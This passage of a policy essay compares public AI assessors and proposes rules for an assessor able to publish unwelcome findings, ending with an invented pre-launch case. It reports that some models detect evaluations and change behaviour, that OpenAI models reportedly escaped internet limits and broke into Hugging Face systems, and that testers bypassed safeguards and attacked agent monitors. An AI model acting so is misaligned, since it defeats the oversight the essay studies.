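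UK AISI also seems to get more out of its access. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none found by the American center, CAISI. Transformer, which made this comparison, favors a stronger CAISI, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work on AI policy, but the comparison is easy to check. It may understate CAISI's work, because CAISI does some of its tests in classified settings and companies may not be free to describe the results.

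Those documents offer some evidence of how companies react to unwelcome findings. A company that publishes another body's list of flaws in its own product must consider that body competent. UK AISI has published broader criticism too. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that the institute's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tried. Developers kept working with the institute in 2026 despite this unwelcome conclusion. But criticism of the whole industry does little harm to any one company, and the companies fixed many of the individual flaws before release. UK AISI has not had to defend a public judgment that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

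When an assessor has to negotiate for access to a model, the developer can delay it, and finished reports don't show this. Google gave UK AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 only after releasing it to the public, and the institute could do nothing about the delay. British legislators accused the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. Models that anyone can download are easier to obtain, and in July 2026 AISI published cyber tests of two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A month earlier, officials had reportedly told the American center to stop publishing. A second country's assessor can thus keep some information public when the first stops publishing, at least about models that both can test.

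The institute is also close to its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Transformer credits such ties for UK AISI's influence across government, which is probably the best available evidence that closeness can help an assessor. But UK AISI's independence from its own government is untested, because no dispute has become public in which it criticized a plan the prime minister cared about, such as a deal to bring an AI company's investment to Britain.

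Both national institutes face a difficulty that Allen Astin's Bureau of Standards did not face when it tested batteries. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent AI models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior, and that even full access to a model's internal workings and training records does not solve the problem. Rost concludes that disclosure does less good as models become more capable. The paper's comparison of six ways of governing AI rests on one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, but the basic concern doesn't depend on those ratings. An institute could, in good faith, report a passing result that is wrong. Adverse findings are less exposed to this problem, because a model that hides an ability during a test looks safer than it is.

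### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, gives the European Commission, the union's executive, the job of supervising general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The office can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if needed. The Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

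The act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of their interests. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the union or belongs in the act's most strictly regulated class. The alert must give reasons, and the AI Office may then use its powers to investigate.

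The panel can therefore raise a problem without being asked, which OTA could rarely do and Nixon's advisers were not supposed to do in public. But the Commission selects the panel's members, and the act allows it to act on an alert without requiring it to. The article on alerts doesn't require anyone to publish them either. The Commission could lawfully do very little about an alert concerning a company it was courting, and the public might never hear of it.

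The Commission has reasons to be reluctant, since it wants Europe to develop its own AI industry and the American government has objected strongly to European regulation of American technology companies. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that the AI Office had arranged to help developers comply with the act, but that dispute was over rules, not a finding. No alert from the panel is publicly known, and the AI Office has not published an adverse evaluation of a frontier model. The office's independence is untested, although it has the strongest legal right to information of any of these bodies.

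### Two international reviews

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general proposes its 40 members, and the assembly appoints them to serve for three years in their personal capacity. The panel summarizes research in annual reports that are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It covers only non-military uses of AI, does not test models and has no right to companies' data.

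The assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel is unusual because a powerful government opposed it before it had found anything. American officials objected to the UN's involvement in AI, not to a conclusion, so the vote doesn't show whether the panel can withstand pressure over its findings. It does suggest that the current administration would give little credence to an unwelcome finding. Answering to many governments should give the panel a reason to be neutral, as Bimber argued about agencies of Congress, but it could also encourage the panel to avoid any statement that would upset a large group of countries.

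Governments agreed to create the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in November 2023. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, nominated experts to advise on it. The British government provides the support staff and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, his field's highest honor, to lead the writing. The report presents evidence about risks and ways to manage them but makes no policy recommendations. Governments' nominees comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the text.

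This arrangement settles who controls the draft better than anything at the two national institutes. Such freedom is easier to grant to people who review published studies, since they have no secrets to reveal and can't surprise a company with a new test. Like the physicists who studied missile defense from open sources in 2022, the writers avoid security review but can't assure readers that private data wouldn't change their conclusions.

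The United States took part in the first full International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, but did not endorse the second, in February 2026. The administration was then withdrawing from many international bodies, and it did not publicly cite a particular finding as its reason. Bengio's group published anyway, so the report lost some authority but none of its content. The report's independence is otherwise untested. Britain could stop paying for the report, but no one has reported a finding that made the British government want to.

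The table puts the five questions to each body and adds what its record shows so far.

| Question | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office and panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can remove? | The Commerce Department, reportedly under White House influence | The British government | The European Commission | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers |
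| Who pays? | Congress, plus a federal loan | The British government | The EU | The UN and voluntary donors | Mainly the British government |
| Who grants access? | Companies, by agreement | Companies, by agreement | The law | Nobody; it uses existing research | Nobody; it uses existing research |
| Who reviews the draft? | No rule in law | No rule in law | The AI Office for evaluations, the panel for alerts | The panel | Experts and governments' nominees, but the writers decide |
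| Who decides on publication? | The administration | The institute and its department | The Commission | The panel | The chair and writers |
| Has it survived an unwelcome finding? | Only about Chinese models | Companies accepted some; untested against its own government | Untested | Untested | Untested |

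## Designing a body that can report unwelcome findings about AI

No public AI assessor has yet been through a fight like the one over SDI, so anyone designing an assessor to better withstand one has to rely on evidence from older disputes, mostly about missile defense. Some of that evidence applies to AI better than the rest.

### Where the comparison with missile defense breaks down

The Pentagon owned SDI and Congress paid for it, so legislators who believed an adverse finding could cut the program's budget. Private companies own the frontier models and raise their own money, so legislators have no budget line to cut. An administration can still have a stake in a launch, because it has promised jobs or wants the model for its own agencies. Companies also have trade secrets to protect and can sue an assessor.

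Frontier models change much faster than missiles, too. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, put the average gap between a leading company's releases at about two months, or 61 days. The Pentagon's security review of the physicists' study took 197 days, from September 1986 to April 1987. At today's pace, a company would release

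197 ÷ 61 ≈ 3

new models while officials read the draft.

Assessors may depend on the companies for staff as well as access. Ten of the 15 physicists in the 1987 group worked outside the armed forces and the laboratories with large defense programs. People who can test a frontier model are scarcer. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool that overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and the evaluators they hire, and warn that the two groups often think about AI risk in similar ways.

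An insider's warning may persuade fewer people than theories of expert advice predict. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that few people really trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. When a company calls its own product dangerous, some listeners may suspect that it is also advertising how powerful the product is.

Carter could calculate the spread of a laser beam from an undisputed formula, but AI assessors have much less settled theory to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the speed of technical change. Standard methods for calculating nuclear accident risk assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) considers this assumption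 a poor fit for AI models, which people use in open-ended ways. However, AI assessors can run the model, whereas Carter had to judge weapons that nobody had built. Forecasts about AI may therefore be less credible than forecasts about lasers, but test results that others can repeat may be more credible.

Secrecy also has a stronger justification for AI reports than it had for OTA's. OTA's three missing chapters were general, but a report on an AI model could contain a prompt that anyone could use the same day. That risk justifies withholding the prompt, but it rarely justifies withholding the fact that one exists.

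Because of these differences, an AI assessor needs faster procedures and firmer rights against companies than OTA had. The differences matter least for the evidence about officials who block reports, because an official who can hold back a draft has the same power whether the draft is about lasers or software.

### Six rules and how well the evidence supports them

The table gives one rule for each of the five questions, plus a sixth for the program owner. "Strong" means that several cases and the theory of expert advice support the rule. No rule is based on an experiment with legislators. Most of the evidence concerns whether a finding is released at all, which must happen before anyone can believe it.

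| Question | Rule | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can remove? | A fixed seven-year term, with removal only for a stated cause | Moderate | A poor director stays |
| Who pays? | Congress, for several years at a time, with some work that the law requires | Moderate for required work, weak for multi-year money | Less control over spending |
| Who grants access? | The law, both before release and during use inside the company | Moderate | Delay, and risk to trade secrets |
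| Who reviews the draft? | A standing panel that includes supporters of the launch but has no veto | Weak | Time, and more people who know secrets |
| Who decides on publication? | The assessor, by a deadline, with a secret annex | Strong | Hasty reports |
| Who must answer? | The company and any agency that backs the launch | Weak | Legal risk for the company |

### A director whom the president cannot fire

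Neither Allen Astin nor the AI center's recent directors had any legal protection from dismissal, while the comptroller general, who heads GAO, has a great deal. GAO has published awkward findings under presidents of both parties, but it differs from the other bodies in many ways, so the comptroller general's long term may be only part of the reason. A seven-year term for an AI assessor would outlast any single presidential term, and a ban on reappointment would remove the temptation to please whoever makes that decision.

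Since June 2026 this rule has been much harder to apply inside the executive branch. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect members of any commission that wields executive power. On the same day, the court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the bank's distinct history, but that reasoning would not protect a three-year-old AI office.

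The court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. An assessor that could order a company to hand over a model or postpone a launch would almost certainly be exercising such power. The more power Congress gives the assessor over companies, therefore, the less it can protect the director from the president.

But the court also said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. The assessor would therefore be safest within Congress, preferably in GAO, which legislators need for other work. The assessor would test models and report the results, and leave it to the executive branch to issue orders.

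If Congress kept the assessor in the Commerce Department, it could still require Senate confirmation of the director, published reasons for any removal, and a deputy who takes over with full powers when the post is vacant. It could also put a board in charge and require a quorum or votes from both parties. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all, and a deadlocked board would not publish adverse findings.

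A drawback of making a director hard to remove is that a bad one stays. An assessor that can only report cannot block a policy, so elected officials can read its finding and go ahead anyway, provided they are willing to do so in public. This answers the more serious objection, that voters cannot remove an expert who obstructs a policy they chose.

### Money for several years

Budget decisions ended OTA and the Danish board's public grant, but there is very little evidence that multi-year funding would have saved either. No comparable assessor had money guaranteed for several years, and Congress can cancel money it has already promised.

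The Congressional Budget Office's survival suggests that an assessor is safer when the law requires its work. Congress could, for example, bar federal agencies from buying a frontier model until the assessor has reported on it, with a deadline so that the assessor could not block a purchase by delaying its report. The law should also set a minimum staff size, which might have protected the Pentagon's testing office from its 2025 staff cut.

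The assessed companies should not choose or pay the assessor directly. Kalkar and colleagues point to the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, and a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency went to another. The experiments on doctors give only mixed support for this recommendation.

Taxpayers may fairly ask why they should pay to test the products of some of the world's richest companies. Congress could charge those companies a fee that goes to the Treasury and fund the assessor separately, so that no company could shrink the assessor's budget by withholding its fee.

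### A right to see the model

Under this rule, a company would have to give the assessor each new frontier model at least 30 days before release, along with a version with reduced safeguards, the company's test records and the chance to question its staff. The rule would also cover models that only the company's employees use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A test shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent that.

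Google's delay in giving the British institute a model shows why an assessor needs a legal right of access. The evidence that such a right solves the problem is weaker, since GAO could not enforce its own against Vice President Cheney and the EU AI Office's powers are untested. The idea is at least familiar, because inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, as Charnock and colleagues note.

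An assessor inside Congress could not fine a company that refused to provide evidence. Congress could let the Commerce Department impose fines, but an administration that wanted the launch to go ahead might not do so. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the assessor publish "insufficient evidence" as its finding, which would not require the administration's help. People could then assume the worst about the company, as buyers do in Grossman's model when a seller leaves a box unlabeled.

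Thirty days is about half the usual gap between releases. The assessor can work while the company runs its own final tests, so the real delay should be shorter, but a company will sometimes lose its lead over a rival because of it.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, with some reason. Evaluators could work on the company's premises and wait some months before taking a job with a competitor, but that would not settle every dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes a person familiar with past dealings as saying that what companies consider crucial secrets can overlap with what people need to judge a model's risk. If the company decided what to withhold, it could withhold the information needed to judge that risk. Kalkar and colleagues would give the final decision to a neutral arbitrator, which seems right, though the arbitrator would have to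 rule within days.

### Reviewers who want the launch to go ahead

A standing panel of about a dozen people would read each draft. The company and any agency that backed the launch would together name a third of the members. Members could print a dissent in the report but could not delay or block its release. The panel has to exist beforehand, because nobody can recruit reviewers and get them security clearances in three weeks.

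The evidence for this rule is only suggestive. OTA's broader panels and the weapons scientists in the physicists' group may have won over some supporters of SDI, but neither case isolates the effect of membership. Reviewers from the program might also have caught the physicists' mistake about chemical lasers.

Each added reviewer is another person who could leak, so a rival company's employee should never sit on the panel, even if that person is the best qualified. Critics of the launch may also fear that its supporters on the panel will water down the report. The veto that Warner proposed for OTA's panels would have let them do that. A right to dissent only lets them disagree in print, and if one of them accepts the finding, other supporters will have a good reason to take it seriously.

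### A deadline, and an annex for dangerous details

Officials delayed or withheld the physicists' study, OTA's three chapters, the Garwin report and Coyle's report. The Pentagon's testing office had fewer such problems with the reports that the law required. These cases make the deadline rule the best supported of the six, although they cannot show that a deadline makes people believe a report.

The law would require the assessor to list each evaluation publicly when it began and to publish a summary before the launch, whether the findings were good or bad. Because officials could not choose which results to delay, people would have no reason to treat a missing report as bad news.

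Methods an attacker could use would go into an annex for the company, cleared officials and named legislators from both parties. A classification officer could cut passages from the summary only for reasons listed in the law, and the report would give the number of cuts and their subjects, much as OTA did for its missing chapters.

Short deadlines will produce mistakes, so the assessor should publish corrections as prominently as findings. The best objection to publishing findings is that attackers can learn from even a bare summary which model to use. That is true of models already on sale, and for those the law could allow a short, fixed delay while the company makes repairs. The objection is much weaker before a launch, because outsiders cannot yet use the model. This is probably the safest time to publish an adverse finding, and also when the company and its supporters in government will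 least want it published.

### An answer in public

The company and any agency that backed the launch would have a week or two to state in writing which findings they accept, which they dispute and what they will change. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, to be more than public relations, such an answer needs a named person who made the decision, a date, and a number that someone else can check. The SDIO's 1984 plan was useful to GAO for the same reason.

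A voluntary exchange in 2026 shows how this might work. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published its original review beside an updated one and listed the differences, so anyone can see the criticism as it stood before the company responded. But this is a single case with a willing company, and it concerned the quality of an argument rather than a dangerous product.

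Many answers will be bland because company lawyers will worry that plaintiffs could quote an admission in court. A bland answer is still useful if it promises something by a specific date, because the assessor can then check whether the company kept its promise.

### What current proposals would and would not fix

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in October 2026 that the Pentagon designate existing government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need the AI companies' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would work well when only the company wanted the launch, but if the Pentagon wanted it too, the center would have to criticize its own sponsor.

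*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one. But joining and paying would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out.

Kalkar and colleagues would close that gap by making the fees compulsory. A fund administrator would choose and pay licensed private assessors, called independent verification organizations. A company could object to an assessor's conflict of interest but could not pick a replacement. Assessors would also have to state their methods before testing began, which would make it harder to accuse them of choosing methods to get a bad result.

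This proposal deals with money and access better than the others, but it would take the longest to build because most of the supporting bodies, including the fund administrator, do not exist yet. Its publication rule is weaker. The full report would go to the company, the oversight body and, where necessary, a regulator or court, while the public would get only a statement of the overall result and its limits. That would be enough only if the statement had to describe an adverse result plainly. The four authors also work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, which would presumably gain business from the plan.

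Several states have started with more limited programs. A law California passed in September 2026 lets organizations earn official recognition as assessors but doesn't require companies to use them. Connecticut will choose up to five assessors for a pilot, and companies that pass an assessment can use the result as evidence in civil suits. That gives companies a reason to take part, but also to prefer a lenient assessor.

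Some of the companies favor bringing assessors inside. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work in their offices with access much like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues report that METR had already tried this. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and another group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at important infrastructure data.

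Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive facts but not unfavorable ones, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions. This is a good rule for publication, and embedded evaluators would probably find more than any outsider could. But because the companies choose the evaluators and can end the arrangement, they would also have the least protection if they found something terrible. In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although both had promised them editorial independence the month before.

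Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed setting up an industry standards body to test models. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against it. Such a body could set standards quickly, but its members would be the companies whose models it tests, so people who already distrust the industry would have little reason to believe its favorable verdicts.

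Rosenbacke and colleagues instead ask who, inside and outside a company, can stop the training or release of a model. They want companies to publish their answers now. Contracts and then laws would follow, with an outside supervisor who reads the full record of each major decision and can order a stop. They would treat a stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact." Judging these answers takes less access than testing a model, so a supervisor could start soon. But a company with an excellent procedure for stopping could still fail to notice the danger. In the United States, a federal supervisor with the power to stop a launch would also exercise executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its head. That is a good reason to keep the supervisor separate from the assessor.

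### Audits in Illinois and bills in Congress

Illinois has gone furthest in law by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies from January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated expertise and must examine the company's internal controls. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company beyond the fee, which cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Wilson Sonsini notes that these include unredacted versions of documents the company has published.

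These are good rules on access, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. It also has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a "high-level summary," according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so it controls what most people will read. The audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass even if its model is dangerous. At the current pace, it would also release about six models between audits.

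The Illinois law also includes an anonymous channel for employees' warnings, which may matter more than the annual audit because employees may notice a danger long before an auditor does. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the person who reported receives monthly updates, and the company's directors receive quarterly summaries.

Two federal proposals from 2026 would give the Commerce Department's center statutory duties. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from June, would have the center license private organizations to audit frontier models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organizations licensed through the Commerce Department, and would have the center write the standards.

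The center's required work would make it harder to abolish. The draft act would also protect licensed assessors from lawsuits, except in cases of willful misconduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended similar protection for outside evaluators, and it would help anyone who has to criticize a company with good lawyers. But Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of the bills lists no fixed term for the center's director and no right for the center to publish its own findings. Licensing also creates a new weakness, because an administration that can revoke an assessor's license can punish an unwelcome finding without firing anyone.

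### A finding three weeks before launch

Suppose that an American company is about to release a model on a date the president has already announced, and that the administration wants its own agencies to use it. Twenty-one days before the launch, the assessor's staff find a way around the safeguards. The model then takes over the control system of a simulated power company in 4 of 20 attempts. The previous model never managed it. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

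The danger is probably real, but the testers cannot yet say how large it is. If the model's true success rate were only 2 percent, four or more successes in 20 attempts would occur in about one of every 1,700 such tests. But the result is compatible with any rate from about 6 to 44 percent, so a supporter of the launch could reasonably ask for more tests.

First, suppose the assessor serves at an official's discretion and depends on a voluntary agreement with the company. This informal arrangement can work quickly and well. The director calls the company the same day, its engineers block the trick within a week, and the public never needs to know. A company may also be more open with testers who will not publish what it tells them.

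The trouble starts if the company replies that a proper repair will take six weeks. The director has to tell the Commerce Department, which tells the White House. An official who wants the launch to go ahead has several options that don't require disputing the finding. He can ask for more tests with no deadline, or restrict the results to a few people in the White House. If the director objects, the department can announce a replacement. The company could also end the agreement, which would leave the testers without a model to test. The launch then goes ahead on schedule, and legislators do not know about the finding.

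A tester might then leak the result to a newspaper. Without a published report, the White House could call it a preliminary result from a disgruntled employee, and nobody outside could check that claim.

Officials who disliked the company could also use their discretion to shut the model down over the same four successes, and the company could not answer a report it had never seen. For the same reason, outsiders could not judge the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

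Now suppose Congress has put the assessor inside GAO and adopted all six rules. Two days after the finding, the assessor has to notify the company, the Commerce Department and the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees. The company gets the full method and starts work on a repair. Over the next week, the staff run 80 more attempts while the company's nominee on the review panel watches. The model succeeds in 16, which brings the total to 20 out of 100 and narrows the plausible range for its success rate to 13 to 29 percent. The nominee agrees that the attack works but writes a dissent arguing that a real power company would notice it.

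Nine days before the launch, the draft goes to a classification officer, who has five days to read it. Three days before the launch, the assessor publishes a summary reporting that once someone had bypassed the tested version's safeguards, it could take over a simulated power company's controls in about a fifth of attempts. The summary omits the method, which is in the annex. The company and the administration then have to respond, and the president can postpone the launch, limit it to selected customers or go ahead.

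This design also has weak points. The company might deliver a new version of its system four days before launch and say it had fixed the problem. The assessor could not test the new version properly in time, and would have to report that the old one failed and that nobody independent had checked its replacement. The company might also ask a judge to block the summary as a breach of trade secrets, and a temporary order lasting two weeks would be enough to delay it until after launch. The law could make this harder by sending such disputes to an arbitrator with a deadline, but it could not rule out a lawsuit.

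Classification is a harder problem because a deadline alone cannot solve it. If the officer has not finished with the summary after five days, or marks all of it secret, staff with clearances could face prosecution for publishing it. The law could instead entitle the assessor to publish a one-sentence notice, with wording agreed in advance, that it has made a serious adverse finding about a named model. The notice would contain no evidence, but legislators would know what to ask for. The committee members whom the assessor had already notified would know more, as Congress did when it had OTA's classified report.

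If Congress had put the same assessor in the Commerce Department, the president could probably dismiss the director during those three weeks, whatever the statute said. The director would be safer inside GAO, but the president could still ignore the finding, as Congress at first ignored the published reports on the supersonic airliner. The company's allies in Congress could also cut the assessor's budget the following year without mentioning the model.

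The assessor could also be wrong. Nobody was defending the simulated power company, an objection raised in the dissent. If the president postponed the launch and the attack then failed in every exercise on a real network, the AI developer would have lost weeks to its rivals over a false alarm, and the next adverse finding would be harder to believe.
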